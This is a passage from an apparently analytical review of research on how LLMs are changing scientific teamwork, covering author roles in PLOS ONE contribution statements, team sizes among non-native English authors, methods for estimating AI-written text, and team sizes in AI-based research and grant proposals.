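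*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) points to slightly smaller teams on papers with a high AI-writing score. In PLoS journals, these papers had 5.81 authors on average, against 6.07 for similar papers with a low score. In Nature Portfolio journals, the averages were 8.50 and 8.75, a difference that could be due to chance. With teams this large, a difference of about a quarter of an author is weak evidence about the share of single-author papers.

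Matsui found that LLMs had altered more of the text in team papers than in solo papers in 2024, by 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points across the five arXiv fields examined. AI help with writing therefore cannot easily explain why solo papers in particular stopped declining. Help with programming or data analysis might explain it, but such help cannot be detected from the wording of an abstract.

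## Who does what inside research teams since ChatGPT

AI can change what each coauthor does without changing how many there are. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) looked for such changes in the CRediT statements of 117,211 papers with two or more authors, published between 2018 and 2025 in PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers most fields of science. By 2025, authors took part in fewer tasks than in 2022 and shared fewer of them with their coauthors. The change is small, and a new authorship rule at PLOS may account for part of it.

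### Why researchers who can do more might do less

Bianchini and Coroama use the same kind of trade-off as Becker and Murphy, but for a single task, such as writing. The team chooses the number of people, n, that gives the largest value of

f(n, L) − Γ(n, L)

Here f is the value of the work, Γ is the coordination cost, and L is the ability that an LLM gives each researcher. Bianchini and Coroama assume that an extra person adds less when L is high, because the LLM already supplies part of the knowledge that person would bring.

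Suppose a second writer would improve a paper by 5 units and a third by 3, but meetings and merging drafts take away 2 units for each extra writer. The team uses three writers because even the third adds more than is lost. If an LLM halves what the extra writers add, to 2.5 and 1.5, the third adds less than is lost, so the team drops to two. But if the LLM also halves the loss, to 1, the team keeps all three. The prediction that LLMs will reduce the number of people per task therefore fails if they make cooperation easy enough.

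Agrawal, McHale and Oettl argued that AI can "open" a task to people without special training. The number of researchers able to analyse data can grow even as each paper needs fewer of them to do it.

Bianchini and Coroama also argue that LLMs make tasks more separable by making work easier to hand over. Researchers often stay involved in a task because someone needs a small piece of their knowledge. The person who designed a study may join the analysis only to explain one assumption, and the analyst may join the writing only to interpret one odd result. An LLM can document the code, explain it to the writer and turn technical output into text. Each researcher can then concentrate on what they do best, even though they could now do more of the project themselves.

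Researchers who can do more with an LLM might also need fewer coauthors. An economist might do the coding as well as the writing, and the coauthor who used to write the code might no longer be on the paper. If each task needs fewer people, either the authors' roles become narrower or the author list becomes shorter. Bianchini and Coroama predict narrower roles but make no prediction about team size. In their sample, the average team shrank from 6.6 authors in 2018–19 to 6.2 in 2024–25, but they do not attribute the decline to LLMs.

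### Task participation and task overlap

Bianchini and Coroama grouped the 14 CRediT roles into six tasks: ideation, data and coding, execution (including experiments and formal analysis), writing, coordination, and funding and resources. Task participation is the share of a paper's authors with a role in a given task.

Task overlap measures how similar the authors' roles are. For each pair of authors, it divides the number of tasks they share by the number that at least one of them does. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity, and the paper's score is the average over all pairs. Take an invented paper by Ana, Ben and Carla, and suppose that an LLM lets Ana and Ben finish the writing without Carla:

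| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | ideation, writing | ideation, writing |
| Ben | ideation, execution, writing | ideation, execution, writing |
| Carla | execution, writing | execution |
| Participation in writing | 100% | 67% |
| Tasks per author | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Ana and Ben | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ben and Carla | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ana and Carla | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average overlap | 0.56 | 0.33 |

When Carla stops doing one task, all three measures fall. Two of them are linked, because the average number of tasks per author is the sum of the participation shares. In the example, the shares before the change are 67% for ideation, 67% for execution and 100% for writing, which add up to 2.33 tasks per author. When participation falls, authors' roles become narrower by definition, so neither result is independent evidence for the other.

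### Small changes since 2022

Bianchini and Coroama compared each year with 2022, adjusting for field, team size, the number of countries involved and the authors' experience.

| Task | Participation before 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) | Fewer people per paper in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | rising | −2.7 | 0.27 |
| Ideation | stable | −2.6 | 0.26 |
| Coordination | stable | −1.4 | 0.14 |
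| Execution | stable or falling slightly | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| Data and coding | rising | about 0 | about 0 |
| Funding and resources | falling | no clear change | no clear change |

The changes in how a ten-person team organises itself are too small for most readers of its papers to notice. About one in four papers by teams of this size has one fewer person involved in the writing. The average author takes part in 0.08 fewer tasks, so a ten-author paper loses 0.8 of its roughly 32 author-task pairings. Overlap fell by 0.018, from about 0.52.

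The changes across tasks only partly fit the theory. Bianchini and Coroama expected the largest effects in data analysis, coding and writing, and a more moderate effect in ideation. Participation in writing fell the most, but participation in ideation fell almost as much. Participation in data and coding dipped below its earlier trend and then returned to its 2022 level, although scientists in OpenAI's survey said that AI saved them more time on code than on any other task. Participation in coordination, which includes supervising doctoral students, also fell, although teams generally don't leave that supervision to an LLM.

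Starting the comparison in 2022 may make the changes look more like a new direction than they are, because authors' roles had been getting broader until then. Tasks per author were almost the same in 2024–25 as in 2018–19 (3.21 compared with 3.22), as was overlap (0.518 compared with 0.520). Participation in writing was higher, at 79.2% compared with 77.8%.

Bianchini and Coroama argue that the earlier rise would have continued without LLMs. But they base the expected trend on only four years, 2018 to 2021. Two of those were pandemic years, which they leave out of their simpler comparison because the pandemic disrupted collaboration. Teams may have shared more tasks during the pandemic and then returned to their old habits. This explains the declines in ideation and execution less well, because participation in each, after adjustment, was still 2.2 points lower in 2024–25 than in 2018–19.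 These two declines are therefore the most dependable.

### New and established teams

People who have worked together before have habits about who does what, and changing them takes effort and may reopen arguments about credit. Bianchini and Coroama therefore expected LLMs to change new teams more than established ones, and found that they did. In new teams, participation in writing was 3.0 points lower by 2025 than in 2022, compared with 2.7 for ideation, 1.6 for coordination and 1.0 for execution. Established teams did not depart significantly from their earlier trend in any task.

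Established teams wrote only 14,983 of the papers, so a change of the same size would have been harder to detect among them. But Bianchini and Coroama also directly compared how the two groups changed after the end of 2022. The change was about two points more negative in new teams for ideation, execution and coordination, and 1.4 points more negative for writing. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

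It is less clear that habits explain them. A team counts as established only if exactly the same authors have published together before, so five people who have collaborated for ten years become a "new" team when a doctoral student joins or one member leaves. About 90% of the papers come from teams that are new in this broad sense.

Bianchini and Coroama also grouped new teams by the share of members with previous ties. If habits hold back change, teams with many old colleagues should have changed least. Yet overlap and participation in writing fell below trend in all three groups, including the one in which between half and three quarters of the members had worked together before. Only execution fitted the expected pattern: it fell clearly in the two groups with fewer previous ties but not in the third.

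Established teams were also smaller than new ones in 2018–19, with 4.2 members on average compared with 6.9, and 89% of their authors took part in the writing. A group of four where nearly everyone writes may have few members whose help the others could do without. Following the same teams over time would be more conclusive, but only 213 of them published in PLOS ONE both before and after the release of ChatGPT.

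The results also vary by field. Bianchini and Coroama tested whether eight measures departed from their earlier trends in 2023 to 2025 in each of 21 fields. All eight did in medicine, six in economics and five in the social sciences. None did in business, decision sciences or the health professions. The result for economics is more striking than the one for medicine, because economics has only 2,471 papers, while medicine supplies 37% of the total, which makes even small changes detectable.

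Of the 168 tests, 48 have marks. Chance alone would produce about 17 at the lenient threshold Bianchini and Coroama used, so the changes are real in some fields, but many individual marks may be due to chance. The marks also do not show whether a figure was above or below its trend. Business and mathematics had some of the largest breaks in Matsui's count of solo papers but have few or no marks here, so the two kinds of change do not seem to occur in the same fields.

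### Narrower roles and wider interests

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, analysed role statements from 137,120 papers and kept the 14 roles separate. The average author had 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Overlap between authors' roles rose from 0.371 in 2020 to 0.379 in 2022, then fell to 0.357 in 2025. Papers included slightly fewer kinds of role, but the number of roles per author fell mostly because fewer authors shared each role.

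This is largely the same result as Bianchini and Coroama's rather than independent evidence, because PLOS journals published 128,613 of the papers, or 94%, over the same years. Zheng and colleagues do not report separate figures for the other 8,507. They do show that the decline does not depend on grouping the roles into six tasks. Papers from other journals could provide independent evidence. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count of about 850,000 papers from 2024 alone that include CRediT roles.

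Zheng and colleagues also measured how often each role appears on papers. Between 2020–22 and 2023–25, the share of papers with a software role rose from 40.6% to 43.4%, and the share with a validation role from 54.1% to 55.2%. Roles in conceptualization, formal analysis, supervision and funding became less common. The rise in validation is consistent with people now having to check AI's work, but an increase of one percentage point is weak evidence for this.

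The rise in software roles could come partly from a change in the mix of fields the journals publish. In Bianchini and Coroama's sample, engineering and computer science grew from 5.5% of PLOS ONE papers in 2020–22 to 10.1% in 2023–25. If software roles are 40 percentage points more common in those two fields than elsewhere, this change alone would account for about 1.8 points of the 2.8-point rise. Among papers from 2023 to 2025, those with higher AI-writing scores were more likely to have software and validation roles even after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for field, which is harder to explain by the mix of fields.

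Researchers published in a wider range of fields even as their roles within papers narrowed. Zheng and colleagues tracked the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share publishing in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Established scientists moved further from their previous work than they had before, while junior scientists changed little.

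The sample includes only people with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. That favours scientists who were productive after ChatGPT came out, and people who write more papers tend to cover more fields. But the increase remained when Zheng and colleagues compared each scientist with their own earlier record and adjusted for how many papers the scientist published each year.

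### Interdisciplinary work without interdisciplinary partners

A biologist who wants to publish in engineering would normally look for an engineer. If an LLM can explain the engineering, the biologist may not need one. To test this, Zheng and colleagues scored how interdisciplinary each scientist's papers were:

RS = Σ p(c) × p(k) × d(c, k)

The sum runs over all pairs of fields, where p is the share of the scientist's papers in a field and d is the distance between two fields, which is small if the same papers often cite both. Someone with half of their papers in each of two fields at a distance of 0.4 scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, close to the actual average in 2025. Zheng and colleagues gave each scientist's collaborators a score the same way, based on each collaborator's main field.

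Zheng and colleagues then divided the scientists by AI-writing score and matched high scorers with low scorers in the same field, at the same career stage and with similar output. In both groups, scientists with a wider range of collaborators did more interdisciplinary work. The link was weaker among high scorers, and it weakened further after 2022. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some scientists increasingly combine fields while relying less on partners from those fields.

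This is some of the most direct evidence for the substitution view, but scientists still worked with partners from outside their main field, whose share of collaborators rose from 40.9% in 2022 to 43.7% in 2025. The share was larger for scientists with high AI-writing scores than for others, and the gap grew. Scientists with high scores seem to have expanded their own range even faster than that of their collaborators.

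The scientists with high scores were also more interdisciplinary before ChatGPT existed, so LLMs cannot have created the whole difference. People who like trying new fields may also like trying new tools. The score is a rough guide to who uses AI. Bianchini and Coroama tested two methods of detecting AI-written text and gave up on both because the methods often classified papers from before LLMs as AI-assisted. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this error by setting their threshold for a high score at three times the level in papers from before ChatGPT.

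The weaker link may have another cause. Since 2022, scientists who publish across many fields have increasingly worked with each other. Zheng and colleagues score collaborators by their main field, so a biologist who also knows engineering counts only as a biologist. If such people supply the engineering, a team can be more interdisciplinary than its members' main fields suggest, and a human generalist rather than an LLM would be doing the missing engineer's work.

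### A new authorship rule in 2023

Like Matsui's study, neither of these has a control group. Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge this but say they know of no other development that could explain the size, timing and pattern of the changes. PLOS made one in May 2023.

PLOS used to require every author to have helped draft or revise the paper. Under its current policy, which Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024) date to May 2023 in *Beyond Authorship*, someone can instead qualify by helping to design the study, collecting or analysing data, or creating software. Kiermer (2023) defended this approach in *Authorship practices must evolve to support collaboration and open science*, arguing that a strict writing requirement leaves out people who made other important contributions.

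The new rule removes a reason to give everyone a writing role, and it lets people who did only one or two tasks be listed as authors. Either effect would lower participation in writing, the number of tasks per author and the overlap between authors' tasks. Neither Bianchini and Coroama nor Zheng and colleagues discuss the rule. In Bianchini and Coroama's study, writing contributed 0.027 of the 0.08-task decline, so the rule could directly explain up to about a third of it.

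The rule probably cannot explain everything. It could have lowered participation in ideation by 2.6 points only if roughly 4% of all authors were newcomers who qualified without taking part in ideation. If most of them had worked on data or software, participation in data and coding should have risen by about two points, but it ended where it had been in 2022. Average team size did not grow either. The rule applied equally to established teams, but their participation in writing did not fall below its trend.

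The old rule may also have had little effect. In 2018–19, when every author was supposed to have helped with the writing, more than a fifth of PLOS ONE authors had no writing role. PLOS's *guidelines transparency for author contributions* (2018) reports that PLOS Medicine checked that all authors met all the criteria, and that the publisher's experience at its other journals was different. PLOS Medicine is also exempt from the new criteria. If participation in writing fell there as much as in PLOS ONE, the new criteria could hardly be the cause.

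### What a declared role covers

At PLOS, the submitting author enters everyone's roles, which the others are supposed to have agreed to. The entries are not always accurate, and the declared roles do not always justify authorship. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva found at least one author with insufficient roles, such as obtaining funds or supervising, in 9.14% of PLOS ONE papers.

*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) partly checks declared writing roles. It identifies who wrote the text from traces that authors leave in the files of papers prepared with LaTeX, a typesetting program. In 362 PLOS ONE papers, 92% of the people identified this way had declared a writing role, but the method identified only 65% of those who had declared one. The others may have commented without editing the file, or done very little. Such errors in declared roles would produce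 a decline only if authors had become stricter about what they declare.

Most CRediT statements also show only whether an author had a role. Authors can add whether they led, shared or supported a task, but *Dragon Kill Points* notes that few do. The categories are broad too. *Method Reporting with Initials for Transparency (MeRIT) promotes more granularity and accountability* cites a survey of 30,770 papers in which 55% of authors had a role in methodology, or about four people on a typical paper with seven authors. One of them may have designed the whole study while another only suggested a statistical test.

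AI could therefore change the work greatly without changing the contribution statements. A programmer who used to spend three months on the code and now spends a week directing an LLM is still credited with the software role. That may be why participation in data and coding is no lower than in 2022. Both studies also end in 2025, before most of the surge in social scientists' use of coding agents, so any effect of agents that can complete a whole analysis would appear mainly in later papers.

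## Team size among authors who write in a second language

Researchers who are not fluent in English have often relied on a coauthor to help with the English in their papers. LLMs now do this quickly and cheaply, so if AI is replacing coauthors, teams led by authors who write in a second language should be among the first to shrink. Teams in PLOS ONE got smaller after 2022. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, found that the decline came from papers led by researchers outside the English-speaking countries.

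### Fewer coauthors and fewer native speakers

Ben-Zion and colleagues analysed 109,393 research articles that PLOS ONE published between 2019 and 2025. They counted first authors as native speakers if they worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, so a Chinese chemist at Stanford counts as a native speaker. Such errors probably make native and non-native speakers look more alike than they are.

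| First author | Authors per paper, 2022 | Authors per paper, 2025 | Change in length of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 6.61 | 6.61 | +5.3% |
| Non-native speaker | 6.54 | 6.06 | +8.9% |

The small gap in team size in 2022 could be due to chance, but the gap in 2025 is too large for that. The groups also diverged in paper length, but reference lists grew by about 4% in both.

Non-native first authors also worked less often with native speakers. The share of their papers with at least one native-speaking coauthor fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a 36% fall, but that is the fall in the odds, or the number of papers with such a coauthor divided by the number without. The share itself fell by 31%. Their yearly odds imply these shares:

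| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 13.9% | 12.3% | 12.2% |

The missing native speakers account for only a small part of the fall in team size. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers with a native-speaking coauthor fell by 4.3 percentage points. If each of those papers had lost one person, the average team would have shrunk by 0.04 authors, but it shrank by 0.48. Even losing three people from each, because a whole foreign group dropped out, would explain only about a quarter of the decline. Most of the missing coauthors must have worked in non-English-speaking countries. Some may have been colleagues with good English, but others may have done the statistics or the laboratory work.

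### The pandemic, politics and a changing mix of authors

The timing only partly fits the spread of AI. Ben-Zion and colleagues link the dip in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which disrupted international collaboration, and the recovery in 2022 to the return of travel. More than half of the fall after 2022 came in 2023, when many of the papers published were by teams that had formed before ChatGPT. The share then hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although AI-assisted writing was still spreading fast. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that AI-assisted writing rose from 52% to 77% of biomedical papers between those years. The authors who most needed help with English may have started using LLMs earlier than the rest, which would explain part of this mismatch.

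Politics could also have separated non-native authors from native speakers. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage, ran from 2018 to 2022. Research has found that it reduced collaboration between American and Chinese scientists, affected other Western countries too, and led Chinese scientists to work more with one another. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite this research but doubt that the programme explains their result, partly because collaboration with native speakers peaked in 2019, a year after it began. This is weak evidence, since many papers published in 2019 came from partnerships older than the programme. A better argument is that collaboration with native speakers also fell among authors in Europe, Africa and Latin America. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much politics contributed.

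The mix of non-native authors also changed. Asian researchers led 51% of the non-native papers in 2022 and 65% in 2025. The comparison of team sizes does not adjust for region or field. If Asian-led papers had one fewer author than other non-native papers, this shift would explain about 30% of the fall in team size. To explain all of it, they would need 3.3 fewer authors, which is implausible when the average is about six. PLOS ONE's growing share of engineering and computer science papers may account for some of the rest. A change that affected every author in the journal, such as PLOS's new authorship rule, is a less likely cause because teams led by native speakers stayed the same size.

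AI therefore remains a plausible cause of part of the decline, but Ben-Zion and colleagues did not measure who used it.

### How an AI-writing score works

Most studies that do try to measure AI use rely on an AI-writing score, which estimates from word patterns how much of a text an LLM wrote or altered. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a widely used version for reviews submitted to AI conferences. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, had an LLM write reviews of the same kind, and counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of both sets. They then treated new reviews as a mixture of the two and looked for the AI share, α, that gives the largest value of

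L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

The sum runs over all sentences x. P(x) is the probability of a sentence's adjectives in human writing, and Q(x) is their probability in LLM writing.

As a simplified example with one word, suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 LLM sentences. If it appears in 7 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the AI share is about (7 − 1)/(30 − 1), or 21%. The full method combines evidence from many words. A paper of 200 sentences would contain "meticulous" only once or twice, so a single paper's score is much less certain than a large collection's. Liang and colleagues designed the method for collections, but later studies also apply it to individual papers.

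Estimates of AI use are above zero even for papers written before ChatGPT. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated, from two million biomedical papers, that AI had produced 3.8% of sentences from non-English-speaking countries in 2021 and 5.7% from English-speaking ones. By 2024 the figures were 19.3% and 17.1%. The 2021 figures are mostly false positives. They were higher for English-speaking countries, perhaps because fluent writers already used many of the words that LLMs favour. By contrast, some detectors that classify one text at a time mistake non-native writing for AI more often than native writing.

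The scores also miss a lot of AI use. Liu and colleagues note that the scores respond only weakly to light proofreading, even when AI has changed the wording. That is a serious gap here, because light proofreading may be what a language partner used to do. Authors can also remove words that sound like AI. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) suggests that people with different language backgrounds may do this to different degrees, which would distort comparisons between them.

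Estimates of AI use also depend on the LLM and instructions used to produce the sample AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies estimated AI use in the same computer science abstracts at 18% and 35%. Their own method needs no sample AI text. It uses data from 2018 to 2022 to project how common certain words would have been without LLMs, then compares that with how common they are. For example, the word "these" was projected to appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained it, at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts must have had AI help. With the best set of words, the estimate for full papers that month was 89%. For all of 2025, it was 72% for non-English-speaking countries and 37% for English-speaking ones. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary has followed its earlier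 trend, although they may be picking up words from the AI text they read.

### Smaller and younger teams

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang and colleagues compared teams by using the word-mixture method to score 144,930 papers from PLoS journals and the Nature Portfolio. The Nature Portfolio data came from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A paper published after ChatGPT's release counted as high-scoring if its score exceeded that of 95% of earlier papers from the same publisher. Zhang and colleagues paired high-scoring and low-scoring papers from the same journal and discipline whose first and last authors had similar records and worked in similar language environments.

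The high-scoring teams were smaller by about a quarter of an author, though the difference was not clear in the Nature Portfolio. They were also younger. In PLoS journals, their members had first published an average of 17.2 years earlier, compared with 17.8 years for low-scoring papers, and the gap in the Nature Portfolio was similar. For missing coauthors to explain the whole age gap in PLoS journals, they would need to have had careers of roughly 32 years. It seems more likely that younger teams use AI more.

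The weaker result in the Nature Portfolio may come partly from the score misclassifying papers. About 5% of papers would exceed the threshold without any AI use. Only 11% of Nature Portfolio papers exceeded it after ChatGPT's release, so nearly half of those could be false alarms. In PLoS journals, 24% exceeded it, so false alarms would make up at most about a fifth. Many low-scoring papers probably had AI help too, given Holzwarth and colleagues' much higher estimates of AI use. Both errors make the high-scoring and low-scoring groups more alike and could hide a larger difference in team size.

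The study also leaves out solo papers. If AI replaces the only coauthor on a two-person paper, that paper drops out of the sample, and the average team size of the remaining AI-assisted papers rises. The exclusion could hide the clearest cases of substitution. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the link between AI and smaller teams is stronger for non-native speakers, so their result is not specific to the language partner. They warn against treating it as evidence that AI replaces collaborators.

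### More papers after the first sign of AI

If writing in English had held researchers back, those who start to use LLMs should publish more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed 168,553 authors on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They counted an author as an LLM user from the month of the first abstract that their detector flagged, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

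| Increase in output | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LLM users | 36% | 53% | 60% |
| Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | 38% | 89% | 89% |
| Authors with "Caucasian" names in English-speaking countries | 24% | 40% | 46% |

The larger gains in Asia are consistent with LLMs removing a language barrier. But Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that part of the increase is a statistical illusion. The more papers someone posts in a month, the greater the chance that the detector flags one. The month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a month with low output. Suppose the detector flags 30% of papers at random. With typical random variation, an author's output in that earlier month will average 70% of its normal level. When it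 returns to normal, it seems to have risen by 1/0.7 − 1, or 43%, although the normal level hasn't changed.

Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis but replaced the detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data", "paper" and "find". The apparent rise in output was as large as with the real detector. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the method exaggerates the rise but argued that some of it is real. They identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023 and compared these authors' output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, which avoids the problem. Output rose by 17% without a control group, and by about 7% with a control group that included future LLM users. They regard the 7% as a minimum. Both figures are well below the original 36%.

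The illusion could also affect the difference between language groups, which the exchange did not cover. It grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, from a false rise in output of 11% when the share is 10% to 43% when the share is 30%. If authors in Asia use LLMs more, the detector will flag more of their papers and their output will seem to rise more, even if LLMs help everyone equally.

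Early users' output may also have been growing anyway when they adopted an LLM. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written text increased more among junior researchers, people who had published on AI, and first authors who had recently published a lot. The detector also cannot identify which coauthor used the LLM, so an author may count as a user because of a colleague. Higher output also does not show that teams got smaller, because people can write more papers with as many coauthors as before.

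### Whether language partners also contributed to the science

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that AI can do a language partner's work. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, they measured how closely 5.65 million papers with authors in non-English-speaking countries resembled American papers in the same field and year. After 2022, papers with signs of AI use moved closer to the American ones than other papers did. Among international teams, the shift was larger when no coauthor worked in an English-speaking country. It was also larger for single-country teams whose language is very different from English. The average shift was small, at 0.4% by 2024, and the measure reflects a paper's subject as well as its style. They conclude that AI partly substitutes for human language expertise, but they did not test whether teams dropped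 anyone as a result.

Journals do not normally grant authorship for language editing alone, so a native English speaker on the author list has usually contributed something else, such as an idea, an analysis or knowledge of what reviewers in the field expect. Someone who edits a colleague's argument also has to understand it, and may notice that a conclusion does not follow. An LLM can make the text fluent without anyone checking the reasoning.

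Kusumegi and colleagues' original study gives some reason to worry about this. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Good prose used to suggest careful work, but may no longer. However, Zhang and colleagues found that papers with higher AI-writing scores received more citations in their first year, about 8% more in PLoS journals for each increase of 0.1 in the score. Neither result is specific to papers that lost a language partner, and publication and citations are both rough guides to quality.

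Some scientific help has probably been lost along with the language help, but the loss looks limited so far. In 2022, five in six papers by non-native first authors already had no native-speaking coauthor, and by 2025 that share had risen by only about one paper in 23. PLOS ONE's contribution statements could show more clearly what kind of help was lost. If the native speakers who no longer appear as coauthors had mostly declared only reviewing and editing, an LLM may have replaced most of what they did. If they had also designed studies or analysed data, their former partners have lost scientific help too.

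## Team size in projects that use AI as a research method

AI is a research method when the results depend on it, for example when researchers train a neural network to find tumours in liver scans. A new method often creates work that nobody on the team was doing before. Someone has to label thousands of scans, train the network and test it on patients from another hospital, so a group of doctors may need to bring in a computer scientist. An LLM used as an assistant, for example to correct the English in a paper, doesn't change the research and can take over work that a coauthor used to do.

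Grant applications can involve AI as a writing assistant or as a research method. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines the first use and links it with success at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, but not at the National Science Foundation. AI-assisted NIH proposals were four percentage points more likely to win funding, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), and they tended to resemble work the agency had already funded. A project can benefit from this help without using AI in its research.

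*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) reports that 9,363 of the 58,746 projects the NIH funded in 2025, or 15.9%, used AI in the research itself. These projects received $675,129 on average, 13.4% more than the rest. They may have needed more staff, or may have been expensive for other reasons. The largest sums went to work such as combining data from different sources, which can be costly with or without AI.

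### Larger teams in grant proposals

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, directly examined staffing in proposals to a large international funder, including those it rejected. They combined keyword extraction with classification by an LLM to establish whether each proposal involved AI, which type and for what purpose. Keywords alone can't identify the purpose, because a proposal to study the ethics of face recognition may contain the same terms as a proposal to track chimpanzees with it.

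Proposals that used AI had larger teams, covered a broader set of tasks and allocated a larger share of their budgets to staff. If AI mainly replaced staff, we would expect the opposite of all three results. They fit the acceleration view better, particularly the growth phase of Fourie's model. The budget result alone would be weak evidence, because a computational project may need less laboratory equipment, which raises the share spent on salaries even if nobody joins the team.

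The projects' later publications were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful ones. Hosseinioun and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI has reorganised research but has not yet made it much more efficient. They compare AI with other general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which was useful almost everywhere but brought its full benefits only after factories had changed how they worked.

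The extra people may not be needed for long. LLMs are increasingly able to help with the activities that expanded in AI projects, especially coming up with ideas and running experiments. A team that now adds a person to design more experiments might leave part of that work to an LLM in a few years.

### Why grants may reward larger teams

A funder's choices can make AI teams look larger even if AI has no effect on the size of the teams that apply. Suppose that half of all proposals have three people and half have seven, whether or not they use AI, so the average is five. The funder approves 20% of ordinary proposals whatever their size. It worries that small teams lack the skills for AI, so it approves 10% of the AI proposals with three people and 30% of those with seven. Funded AI projects then average six people, while other funded projects average five. Because Hosseinioun and colleagues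 also have the rejected proposals, they can compare teams before the funder chooses among them.

Applicants still choose their teams with reviewers in mind. A biologist who has never used machine learning can reassure a panel by naming a computer scientist as a partner, even if a few hours of advice would be enough. A longer list of tasks can make a project look ambitious and justify a larger budget. Applicants whose projects don't use AI have similar reasons to add people, so these reasons explain the difference in team size only if they are stronger for AI projects. They are plausibly stronger for researchers who are new to AI, because they have no earlier work to show that they can use it.

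### Smaller teams on natural science papers

A much larger study of published papers, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), found the opposite. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to concentrate on fields that apply them.

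Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The model's F1-score was 0.875 when checked against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It wrongly flagged a geology paper that used "deep" to describe uncertainty rather than a neural network.

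| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists make up about two thirds of the gap, which raises the question of where they would learn to do research. However, the missing people are not necessarily students, because "junior" here means anyone who has not yet been the last author of a paper, the position that usually goes to the project leader. A technician with twenty years' experience can count as junior.

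The comparison is between different papers, not between the same project with and without AI, so AI papers could have fewer authors because AI suits research that needs fewer people. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics where titles and abstracts often mentioned data, and that this link grew stronger over time. A clinical trial needs people to recruit and examine patients, while a study that applies machine learning to existing scans does not. The people who collected those scans may be credited on an earlier paper instead.

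AI does not always replace laboratory work when it becomes part of the method. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Since its release, researchers have continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and they seem to use the predictions to help with those experiments.

### Careers and topics

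Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of this advantage probably does not come from AI. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper, and prolific authors have more chances to do so. If each paper had the average 0.75% chance of involving AI, someone with three papers would have a 2% chance of being counted, and someone with thirty would have a 20% chance.

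A fairer comparison gives much smaller differences. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.6% more papers a year and receiving 24% more citations. Even these differences may overstate the effect of AI if ambitious scientists are more likely to use it.

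AI users also became project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.3 years compared with 8.7 for non-users. Smaller teams and higher output may explain part of this difference. Every paper has a last author, so a member of a five-person team is more likely to hold that position than a member of a seven-person team, and a person who publishes more papers has more chances.

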